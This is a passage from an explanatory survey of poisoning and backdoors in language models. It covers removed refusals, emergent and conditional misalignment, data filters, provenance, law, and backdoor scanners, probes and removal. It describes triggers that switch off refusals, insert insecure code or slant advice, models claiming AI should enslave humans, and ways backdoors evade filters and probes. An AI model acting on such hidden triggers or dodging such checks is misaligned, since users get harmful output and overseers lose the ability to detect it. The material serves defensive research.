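Bowen and colleagues removed models' refusals without using a trigger. They fine-tuned OpenAI's models on mostly harmless data that included a few helpful answers to harmful questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then gave moderately harmful answers. OpenAI's moderation system detected the change in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and disabled the fine-tuned models. This protected potential users, but a small amount of poison had still changed the models. The same system had not blocked the politically biased GPT-4o, perhaps because hostility towards a politician looks less dangerous than open help with a crime.

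A trigger hides the loss from this kind of test. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor had an ASR above 90 per cent before clean preference training deactivated it. For their test, Souly and colleagues generated 2,000 harmful questions, dropped those the original model was already willing to answer, and removed training questions that resembled the test questions. For each remaining question, they had a refusal from the original model and a harmful answer from another model whose safeguards they had bypassed. A high ASR therefore meant that the trigger had switched off a refusal the model would otherwise have given.

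A model that has lost all its refusals may give dangerous help to any user who asks, whereas a secret trigger mainly benefits the attacker and anyone the attacker shares it with. Poisoned ratings can produce the same backdoor, though at a much higher poisoning rate. With or without a trigger, the user still has to ask for something harmful, unlike with the broader changes that researchers found next.

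### Broadly unethical behaviour

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. Neither the requests nor the answers mentioned security. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. When users asked about other subjects, it sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice.

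The researchers measured this with eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model rated each answer for harm and discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or unethical ones, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1, and the effect was nearly absent in weaker models. The team selected these questions, so the rates do not show how often an ordinary user would get such an answer.

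Three controls narrow down the cause:

- Models trained in a very similar way on **secure code** did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on programming tasks is not enough.
- Models trained to **comply with harmful requests** did comply, but did not show the same broad misalignment. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests. Losing refusals and becoming misaligned are therefore different effects.
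- Models trained on the **same insecure code, with users who asked for it** for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, did not become misaligned on the ordinary questions.

Betley and colleagues concluded from the last control that the apparent intention behind an answer matters as well as its content. An assistant is behaving maliciously if it secretly gives its user unsafe code, but not if it supplies such code as an example for a security class.

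Insecure code is one of several kinds of data with this effect. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips led to misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. They also trained a model on number sequences, in which a reviewer would find no statements about violence or politics. Another model had written the sequences under instructions to be evil, and the trained model gave misaligned answers mainly when the questions had a similar format to the training data.

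#### Why a narrow fault spreads

One explanation is that a model uses some of the same internal features for many kinds of bad behaviour, so training on insecure code would strengthen a feature that also affects advice about health or marriage. In work cited by Betley and colleagues, researchers found that such training strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which was then active on questions unrelated to code. Other researchers changed the amount of misalignment by adding or removing similar patterns in a model's internal activity. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation, but they do not show why training strengthens the shared feature instead of teaching the model about code alone.

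*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another account, in which narrow fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues found that a base model with no safety training became much more misaligned when they fine-tuned it on insecure code than on secure code. They could test it only with questions set inside a programming task, because it answered everything with code. Some answers were hard to classify as either insecure code or misalignment, so the exact rates are uncertain.

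Stopping training early does not reliably prevent misalignment. In one model, the ability to write insecure code appeared before a difference in misalignment did, but both then kept growing, and there was no clear point at which a developer could stop and get only the first. This matters because honest developers, who have no reason to want insecure code, may want to teach some other narrow skill from data that contains bad examples.

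### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Betley and colleagues also trained models that became misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. Such a backdoor changes the model's general behaviour rather than producing one prepared response.

A similar condition can form unintentionally. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with benign conversations, a proposed remedy for emergent misalignment. They asked the eight questions once normally and once with an instruction to format the answer as code.

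| Insecure code in the training set | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, coding format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Earlier work had suggested that misalignment emerged only when at least 75 per cent of the examples were insecure code. The table shows why such a threshold can mislead. The benign conversations removed the misalignment from ordinary conversation, but most of it remained when the prompt resembled the insecure examples. Some misalignment remained in the coding format even when only 5 per cent of the data was insecure code.

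This probably happens for the same reason that clean examples make a backdoor more precise. Benign conversations teach the model to behave well in conversation, but nothing in the data teaches it to behave well when a request looks like the insecure coding tasks. The subject of a question can also trigger misaligned answers. GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes in which 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were sound. It answered ordinary questions well, but gave misaligned answers to three versions of those questions about the sea or seafood between 1.4 and 8.7 per cent of the time.

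The study also found some misalignment in the control models, which were trained on insecure code requested for a security class. When Dubiński and colleagues worded the test questions like requests for teaching material, the GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with only 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o. A legitimate reason for the insecure code therefore prevents most of the effect, but not all of it in GPT-4.1, the newer model.

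Training on benign examples after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone, further training on 10,000 benign examples reduced its rate of misaligned answers in the coding format to 0.41 per cent. That was about ten times its rate on the ordinary questions, but still a considerable success.

Developers have also tried to prevent the damage by adding an instruction to the training prompts that presents the bad behaviour as expected, a method called inoculation prompting. In one test, GPT-4.1 learned to give confident wrong answers to trivia questions under such an instruction, and the instruction became a trigger for misaligned behaviour. When it was present again, the model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 21.6 per cent of the time. The rate was 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 itself had written the wrong answers used in training.

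### Why average scores miss the damage

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, and most of them have nothing to do with the poison. If a share q of the questions touches the poisoned subject or contains the trigger, and accuracy on those questions falls by h, then

fall in the average score = q × h.

MMLU is a widely used set of 14,042 exam questions. If ten of them concern a poisoned subject and the poisoning turns all ten answers from right to wrong, the model's score falls by 10/14,042, or 0.07 percentage points. When Tian and Rizoiu compared a poisoned model with its truthful control on MMLU, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.86 to +0.24 points, so a fall of 0.07 would have been too small to distinguish from noise. If the harm needs a secret trigger, the score does not fall at all, because the test questions normally don't contain the trigger.

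Training itself also changes the score. In that comparison, the poisoned model scored 4.39 points below the original, but only 0.31 points below the truthful control. A developer who saw only the larger drop might mistake ordinary forgetting for poisoning, or overlook real poisoning because some forgetting was expected.

Other benchmarks test the wrong ability. Programming benchmarks usually check whether code produces the right output, which insecure code often does. Tests of truthfulness and harmlessness can also miss falsehoods a model has learned. *Layer of Truth* (2025) taught models false facts through continued pretraining, and six of eight comparisons on such tests showed no significant change. GPT-4o trained on the mixture with poisonous fish recipes also did as well as the original model on a standard test of truthfulness.

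*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* recommends that hospitals test clinical reasoning on realistic, multi-step cases, because these are more likely than exam questions to reveal faulty logic. The guessing game supports this for false beliefs, since it revealed errors that direct questions missed. A more realistic test can reveal a loyalty or a backdoor only if it happens to include the condition that triggers it.

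Harm that needs no trigger can reach ordinary users without further action by the attacker, but an auditor can find it by asking the model about the right subject. The table groups the experiments by whether the harm needed a trigger or another special condition.

| What the user loses | Harm without a trigger | Harm only under a special condition |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Medical misinformation; the false capitals and bushfire story of Tian and Rizoiu | None of these experiments |
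| Secure code | Weak encryption whenever a program used encryption | The formatting style of Tran and colleagues; the year in *Sleeper Agents* |
| Impartial advice | Political bias in the models of Bowen and colleagues | The secret loyalty of Lamerton and Roger |
| Refusals of harmful requests | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in the tests of Bowen and colleagues | The backdoors of Souly and colleagues and of Sanderson and colleagues |
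| Ethical behaviour in general | Emergent misalignment after training on insecure code alone | The triggered models of Betley and colleagues; the diluted data of Dubiński and colleagues |

The division is less sharp than it looks in the table, because a false belief about one subject resembles a backdoor triggered by that subject. But an auditor can guess a subject much more easily than a secret phrase.

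## Screening training data and tracing its origin

Developers have reason to look for poisoned text before training, because deleting it no longer helps once a model has learned from it. They can screen documents for signs of tampering and record where each one came from. Screening works only if poisoned text differs detectably from clean text. Records of origin can help even without such a difference, but they cannot show whether an unknown author was honest.

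### What each filter needs to see

Developers usually start by removing duplicates. A program finds exact copies by comparing hashes and near-copies by looking for shared passages, then keeps one of each. This stops an attacker who publishes the same page thousands of times. But developers often compare whole documents, and two different articles are not duplicates just because the same comment appears under both. Graf and colleagues included a document-level filter in their test of planted comments, and it did not change how many survived. Comparing sentences would find repeated comments, but it would also find quotations, legal notices and other text that legitimate sites repeat.

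Rules about length and symbols, and classifiers that score quality, detect only flaws in a page's form. They may catch gibberish, but they cannot single out fluent falsehoods or tidy but insecure code.

In an older method, the developer trains a classifier with and without each example and rejects the example if it lowers accuracy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), credits this idea to researchers who worked on spam filters. The method suits poison that does general damage, but it misses backdoors because they don't lower accuracy on inputs without the trigger. With a language model, it would also require a separate training run for every document.

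Anomaly detectors look for examples that differ statistically from the rest. The simplest ones count words. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) compared how often each word appeared in a suspect dataset and a reference dataset, then removed examples containing words that were unusually common in the suspect one. It set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 5 per cent of an ordinary dataset. At that rate, screening 52,000 clean examples would remove about 2,600 of them.

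Other detectors use a model's internal activity. In activation clustering, the developer trains a model on the suspect data and groups the examples by the activity they produce, because backdoored examples may form a group of their own. NIST reports that looking for outliers in this way has worked well for image classifiers, and that such methods do better when poison makes up a fairly large share of the data. They may therefore work less well on a web crawl, where a few hundred poisoned documents are a tiny share.

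NIST cites a theoretical result that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without assuming something about the attack. In English letters, for example, "Dear Sir" makes "Yours faithfully" more likely. Statistically, this harmless custom has the same form as a trigger and its payload. A defender can search for the strongest pattern in the data, assuming that it is the backdoor, but the search fails if the assumption is wrong.

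A language model can review examples for meaning and recognise a dangerous instruction or an absurd answer that a word count would miss. It has little evidence to work with when each example looks harmless by itself, or when judging a claim takes knowledge it lacks. Draganov and colleagues partly solved the first problem by having the model look for suspicious themes across 1,000 examples before deciding which to remove. Reviewing every page of a web crawl this way would be expensive, so the method suits fine-tuning data better.

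Graf and colleagues suggest two further checks for web pages but tested neither. One is to compare copies of the same page from successive crawls and treat new text from users as riskier than text that was already there. This requires an earlier copy, so it cannot help with a new page or with a comment that was present in the oldest copy. Another limitation is that most changes to web pages are harmless.

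The other check is to handle comments separately from the main text, since current filters score each page as a whole. A developer could delete comments, apply stricter tests to them, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. The software would have to recognise comments in the page's code. WordPress, a system for running websites, is used on 85.2 per cent of pages with comments, so software that reliably recognised WordPress comments would cover most of these pages. This check would not stop an attacker who writes the main text, and deleting everything users post would remove most of the content of forums and question-and-answer sites. Website owners could also reduce the problem by requiring accounts, limiting how often people post and removing repetitive comments.

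### How well filters have performed

Draganov and colleagues found that two filters, checking word frequencies and having a language model review the examples, stopped standard poisoning attacks. In at least some of these tests, the filters had help that a real defender would lack, such as a full description of the attack. Guardrails also worked in the best of Boisvert and colleagues' results, on poisoned web traces, and Graf and colleagues had success in rewriting gibberish. But the February 2026 study by Draganov and colleagues also found poisoning that survived every data-level defence they tried.

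In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (September 2026), Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a collection of mathematics questions and answers. They designed the poisoned examples to make the finished model reveal questions that other users had contributed. Each poisoned example looked like an ordinary exchange about mathematics.

The researchers tried three programs that find unusual text (CVDD, DATE and SIK), each set to flag 2 per cent of the examples, and a language model that judged relevance, safety and privacy. They scored each one by F1, which combines two measures:

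precision = poisoned examples flagged / all examples flagged

recall = poisoned examples flagged / all poisoned examples

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1, and a detector that finds no poison has an F1 of 0.

| Detector | F1 on instructions | F1 on answers | F1 on both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
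| SIK | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Language model as judge | Not tested | Not tested | 0.024 |

Five of the ten set-ups found no poison. The best one, which examined only the answers, found 38.8 per cent of the poisoned answers, and 36.9 per cent of the answers it flagged were poisoned, which gives an F1 of 0.378. Flagging 2 per cent of the examples at random would score about 0.02, so SIK and the language model were practically useless here.

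DATE's score of 0.038 is based on very few cases. The researchers removed duplicates before running these programs, and judging by their figures, this left only about five distinct poisoned instructions, of which DATE found two. Counting repeated instructions might have detected this attack better, although clean datasets can contain repeats too.

These results are only indirect evidence about backdoors, because the attack was designed to leak data and many backdoor payloads look stranger than a question about mathematics.

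### Why a flag is not proof

In pretraining data, poison is so rare that even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the clean ones. These rates are invented, and far better than those in the mathematics test. The detector would flag

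250 × 0.99 ≈ 248 poisoned documents and

99,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 clean ones.

Only about one flagged document in 400 would be poisoned.

The detector would still be a very good filter. A developer who discarded everything it flagged would lose 0.1 per cent of the clean data and leave only two or three poisoned documents. The loss would matter more if the false alarms came mostly from one dialect or subject.

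A flag would not prove that a document was poisoned, let alone that its author meant harm. Even 100,000 flags would not show that an attack had taken place, because a corpus with no poisoned documents would produce almost as many. Checking them by hand at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours.

A second detector with the same error rates could narrow the search. If its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would confirm about 245 of the poisoned documents and 100 of the clean ones, so 71 per cent of the documents still flagged would be poisoned. In practice, two detectors that look for similar signs tend to make the same mistakes.

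A detector with realistic error rates would do much worse. The best set-up in Furukawa and Oprea's test wrongly flagged about 65 of the 5,040 clean answers, or 1.3 per cent. If its error rates stayed the same on these 100 million documents, it would discard 1.3 million clean ones and find 97 of the 250 poisoned ones. Its precision would fall from 37 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent because poisoned documents are rarer here. It is unclear whether the 153 it missed would be enough for an attack, since Souly and colleagues failed with 100 and succeeded with 250.

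### Recording where data came from

Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from and who changed it. In their 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners recommend that a dataset's owner digitally sign the original version and that anyone who revises the data sign the revision. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The changes go into a record that people can add to but cannot rewrite. Before each training run, the developer checks the certificate of the database that holds the data. If the check fails, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

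Signing data protects it from later tampering, for instance by an insider. It does not help if the data was already poisoned, because a signature on a faithful copy of a malicious web page is still valid. Content credentials, which are secured labels recording who made a file and how, have the same limit. The agencies recommend them but note that they do not establish whether the content is true.

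Records of training data are most useful after someone discovers poison. Programs such as DVC and lakeFS, which Cesarano and Monperrus describe, save fixed snapshots of a dataset, so a developer can tell which version a model was trained on. NIST describes poison forensics, which traces a model's bad behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. If the records link those examples to a contributor, the developer can examine everything else that person supplied.

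Without such records, nobody may know how far a problem has spread. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could list all the image generators derived from the dataset.

Developers can also choose who contributes and limit what each person can control. Furukawa and Oprea compared an attacker who submits complete exchanges with one who can only chat with the developer's own model, which writes the answers. Without poison, the finished model in one test revealed 2.4 per cent of other users' questions almost word for word. The figure rose to 3.5 per cent when the attacker could only chat and to 8.4 per cent when the attacker submitted complete exchanges. Submitting complete exchanges worked better in six of eight comparisons. A developer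 who collects conversations from its own service therefore takes less risk than one who accepts transcripts from strangers, but some risk remains. Checking contributors' identities and limiting how much each can add should reduce it further.

For a finished model, the equivalent record is a bill of materials, which lists the datasets, base model, adapters and software that went into it. If a dataset later turned out to be poisoned, a buyer could look up which models had used it. Even listing the software is hard. Cesarano and Monperrus found that 48 open-source projects for building AI systems relied on 11,508 other packages. A model may also descend from several earlier models made by different organisations, and existing formats cannot represent this ancestry.

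A buyer would also have trouble verifying the list. Training the same model twice does not produce exactly the same weights, so nobody can confirm the stated training process by repeating it and comparing the weights. A hash can show that a checkpoint has not changed since its publication, but not that it was trained as stated.

### Planting harmless poison as a test

A developer can test its own defences by planting harmless poison. To test its filters, it adds marked documents to the raw data and counts how many reach the training set, much as Graf and colleagues did with comments on stored pages. To test its auditors, it trains a model with a harmless backdoor and asks them to find the trigger. The language-switching backdoors in Gaperon could be used for this.

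Developers can also use planted documents to estimate the detection rate, which was assumed in the example with 100 million documents. They cannot measure that rate on real poison, because they don't know how much of it a crawl contains. If the filters remove 990 of 1,000 planted documents, the true rate for documents of that kind is probably between 98 and 99.5 per cent. The rate could be far lower for a kind of poison the developers did not think of.

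Privacy researchers already use a similar technique. NIST describes how auditors insert canaries, which are artificial and easily recognised examples, into training data to measure how much a model reveals about that data. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) also list rounds of TrojAI, a challenge based on data poisoning that tests backdoor detectors.

### Official guidance and law

NIST's taxonomy defines common terms and summarises research, but it is not binding. It distinguishes poisoning that damages a model generally, poisoning that targets a few chosen inputs, backdoors with a trigger, and direct changes to the model. For generative AI, it recommends checking downloaded data against published hashes. It lists filtering as another possible measure but warns that poison may be very hard to find in a large corpus. It also notes that most backdoor defences were designed for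 image classifiers and fixed triggers. NIST therefore suggests treating a model as an untrusted component and designing applications so that a bad output can do little harm.

The taxonomy also covers defences with mathematical guarantees. In one, the developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. A poisoned document can then change only one vote. If 100 models split 60 to 40, an attacker needs at least ten poisoned documents to produce a tie. Each changed vote narrows the margin by two, so a guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would require a margin of more than 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 models. Training that many models may be practical for small classifiers, but hardly for large language models.

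CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, released the joint guidance on data security with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners on 22 May 2025 (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI, including government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies recommend signatures and change records, as well as running anomaly detectors and cleaning the data before every round of training. They also want suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products contain no known compromised data, although this cannot rule out undiscovered poison. They do not prescribe a method for filtering web data, and they call filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

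Two parts of this advice fit badly with what researchers know about backdoors. The first is to add enough clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean data hardly weakened the backdoors they tested, though diluting the poisoned data is still reasonable advice against general damage. The second is to treat gradual changes in a system's performance as ordinary drift and abrupt ones as a possible attack. A backdoor may cause no change in performance until somebody uses the trigger.

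In March 2026, security agencies from eight countries issued revised separate guidance on AI supply chains. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the additions include advice to quarantine and test data before using it internally, and to test whether models behave as expected. NIST was preparing a cybersecurity profile for AI and accepted comments on a preliminary draft until 30 January 2026. The National Law Review reports that NIST asks organisations in the draft to include data poisoning in their risk assessments.

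The European Union's AI Act goes further by making protection against poisoning a legal duty for some systems. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Where appropriate, their technical safeguards must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components, which include checkpoints. The safeguards have to suit the circumstances and the risks, but the article does not name a method or set a detection rate.

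These duties do not yet apply. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which concerns regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

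## Finding and removing a backdoor in a trained model

A company that downloads a checkpoint usually has little besides the weights. It doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor, what would trigger it or what it would do, and ordinary tests show nothing unusual. There are far too many possible triggers to try them all, and a tester who found the right one might still not notice, since a one-sided summary or a slightly insecure program looks like an ordinary mistake.

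Many older defences avoid this search by assuming, for instance, that the defender already has examples of the backdoor at work or knows its payload. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that needs only the model's files.

### Signs of a backdoor

The scanner relies on regularities the team observed in backdoored models. One is that these models tend to repeat the data used to poison them. In a chat model's training examples, a fixed marker shows where the user's message begins. Given only that marker, the model makes up a user's message, and a poisoned model often reproduces a poisoned example, including the trigger. The original trigger appeared in 42 to 95 per cent of these outputs on average, depending on the group of models tested.

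The trigger also changes the model's attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token influences the processing of the current one. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens gave weight mainly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt gave them very little. The pattern was clearest when the payload was a fixed sentence, because the model could then ignore the user's request. It was weaker when the payload was insecure code, because the model still needed the request to write the program.

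A triggered model's output is also less varied. The usual measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. If 20 tokens are equally likely, H is about 3.0. If one token has a probability of 99 per cent and another has the rest, H is about 0.06.

Backdoors often respond to inexact triggers. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time. Models with 8 billion weights often responded to three or more of the trigger's tokens, while another model family was less sensitive. A scanner can therefore expose many backdoors by recovering only part of the trigger.

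### How the scanner works

The scanner goes from leaked text to a verdict in four steps:

1. **Extraction.** It gives the model the opening marker 510 times, varying the settings that control how the model chooses each token.
2. **Isolation.** It removes duplicates and standard text, then groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share. In the largest group, it takes the sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap.
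3. **Ranking.** It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, places each piece before a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score. The ten pieces with the lowest scores go forward.
4. **Testing.** It tries those ten pieces on more prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

Leaving out some corrections, the score for a piece x is

L(x) is a weighted sum of the attention from the prompt to x, the entropy of the output, and the log-probability of the model's normal answer, with weights γ, δ and ζ respectively.

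A real trigger should make all three terms low. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts.

For a fixed payload, the final test compares the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions and raises an alarm if a candidate makes them much more alike. For insecure code, a separate program counts security faults, and the test raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles their rate.

The method of Bullwinkel and colleagues depends partly on knowledge of the payload, although they describe it as assuming none. The extraction step doesn't need that knowledge, but the final test has to suit the payload, and the team also weighted the score differently for its two payloads. Someone would have to devise another test for a backdoor that slants advice.

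### What the scanner found

The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It had poisoned 45 of them itself and downloaded the other two.

| Payload | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed hostile sentence | 41 | 36 detected (88%) |
| Insecure code | 6 | 5 detected (83%) |
| None | 13 | No false alarms |

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 20 per cent, there would be a 5 or 6 per cent chance of seeing no false alarms (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055). The results for clean models also cover only the test for fixed payloads. In one of the five successes with insecure code, the candidate was a scrap of ordinary code that did not resemble the trigger. Without results from the insecure-code test on clean models, it is hard to know whether such a scrap would also raise an alarm in a clean model.

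In three of the five misses with the fixed sentence, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger, so a person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious. In the other two, the trigger was not among the strings the scanner examined.

BAIT, an earlier scanner that works only for fixed payloads, detected 92 per cent of the backdoors in one family of models and 77 per cent in another. Microsoft's scanner detected 100 per cent and 83 per cent, a modest improvement, and it also recovers the trigger.

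These models were heavily poisoned, so it is not surprising that they repeat the poison. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed sentence contained the trigger, and the team trained the models until they stopped improving. The study considered only backdoors planted by supervised fine-tuning, so it does not show whether a model would leak a few hundred poisoned documents scattered through its pretraining data.

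Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several layers of defence. It cannot examine a model that is available only through an online service, and it works best when the payload is a fixed response. Krčo and colleagues cite a backdoor that is triggered by fine-tuning the model. A scan when the model is downloaded could miss this backdoor, so a developer should scan the model again after fine-tuning it.

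### When the trigger is a meaning

A broad trigger with no fixed wording is harder to extract. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to answer with a quotation from the villain whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. They then sampled 512 outputs from the model without giving it a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have set off the payload. About 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that repeated its fine-tuning examples in proportion would have produced the trigger in about 26 of the 512 outputs.

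This experiment tested plain sampling, not Microsoft's full scanner, which varies its settings and searches the results. The share of poisoned training data was also a tenth of that in Microsoft's experiments, which could explain why so little leaked. But the full scanner would also have difficulty with this backdoor, because it looks for recurring strings and people can express love of a book in many different ways. The name of the series might recur, but mentioning it is not enough to trigger the payload.

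Knowing a backdoor's payload doesn't necessarily reveal its trigger. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to work backwards from a known payload to a trigger defined by its meaning. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to identify and state its own trigger.

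### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues' method, activation-matched fine-tuning, does not require knowing the trigger or the payload. The auditor starts with a public model believed to be clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect model. They then run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model, record its internal activity, and train the clean model to reproduce that activity. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not the backdoor.

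The auditor then gives both models a wide range of other prompts. If h(x) stands for a model's internal activity at the end of prompt x, the score is

s(x) = Σ over layers ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖.

A large score means the suspect model is doing something the clean model could not learn from ordinary prompts. The researchers also used a version that compares only the direction of the activity, which usually separated the prompts better.

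The score is useful because it also rises for prompts that are close to the trigger. The researchers tested every suspect model with the same 518 groups of ten prompts, which were generated by another language model without any information about a backdoor. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter scored highest, about six standard deviations above the average. A group expressing obsession with other fictional series also scored unusually high. Neither group contained the actual trigger, but their scores would still have shown an auditor who had never thought of Harry Potter where to look.

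Another backdoor gave slanted political answers only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Groups related to each condition scored highly on their own. This is an advantage over testing by conversation, where the auditor would have had to meet both conditions in one prompt.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored each ranking, with 1 meaning that the groups most relevant to the backdoor filled the top of the list. The rankings for their eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random order. The lowest score came from a public model whose trigger is a fixed string. Bullwinkel and colleagues had tested the same model, and their scanner recovered its trigger almost exactly. This one case suggests that the two methods have different strengths and that an auditor would benefit from using both. The comparison can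 also sort the output of plain sampling. It ranked the question about the fourth book second among the 512 samples.

The method produces a ranked list of groups for a person to investigate. A clean model would also have groups at the top of its list, so the method has no detection rate or false-positive rate to compare with the scanner's. The researchers deliberately included some groups close to the triggers, and all of the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights. Every audit also requires a new round of fine-tuning.

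The choice of clean model matters a lot. When the team tested two backdoors using a clean model from a different family, prompts containing the trigger stood out by three to four standard deviations instead of about seven to ten, and the top of the ranking was much less informative. If both models had learned the same backdoor from shared pretraining data, there might be no difference to find.

The team also tried training the Harry Potter model to stay close to the clean one. This weakened the warning signal, but the backdoor then worked at most 48 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent. The result is encouraging, though the team tried this on only one backdoor.

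### Probes that watch for the payload

A probe checks a model's internal activity while it is running, which may reveal a backdoor when someone sets it off. The simplest kind calculates

score = w · h + b,

where h is the activity at one point in the model and w is a direction that separates two kinds of behaviour. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

In 2024, Anthropic built such probes for the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers found the direction using pairs of short texts that differed only in the answer to a question. In one pair, the question was whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, and the answer was yes in one text and no in the other. The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the payload. The probes still reached an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour scored higher than a randomly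 chosen normal case more than 99 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probes also performed well across several base models and triggers.

An operator could run a probe alongside a deployed model and stop the payload without learning what the trigger is. A probe cannot show before release that a model has no backdoor, because there is nothing to detect until the trigger appears. Running a probe also requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers of an online service don't normally have.

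Later work suggests that a probe may not transfer well to another model. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested probes on a related attack, in which malicious content plants false entries in an assistant's stored memory. Within a single model, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99. When probes were transferred to other models, they scored 0.48 to 0.54 (no better than guessing) with one method of matching the models' activity and 0.74 to 0.85 with another.

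The sleeper agents may also have been unusually easy to detect. Researchers had trained them to switch between two sharply different kinds of behaviour, which could leave a strong internal signal. A model that occasionally omits an unfavourable fact might produce a much weaker signal, or none that resembles an admission of danger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the signal may also differ in another model family or in a backdoor trained to defeat a known probe.

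*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. It studied backdoors that switch off refusals, comparing internal activity for harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a trigger. In the middle layers, adding the trigger moved the activity for harmful requests towards that for harmless ones. A probe that looks for harmful requests might therefore give a lower score exactly when the backdoor is active.

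### Removing a backdoor

A developer can try to remove a backdoor without finding it first, but then cannot measure the result. Researchers do this by calculating the attack success rate (ASR) after removal, which requires knowing the trigger. The four main approaches to removal change the model in different ways.

**Further clean training** teaches the model normal behaviour in the hope of overwriting the backdoor. It needs clean examples and either the weights or a service that can fine-tune them. Li and colleagues tested fine-tuning on safety data against four kinds of backdoor in five models. The average ASR fell from 65.2 to 22.6 per cent, but the results varied widely between models. The ASR remained above 50 per cent in two models from the Llama family and fell to about 3 per cent or less in the other three.

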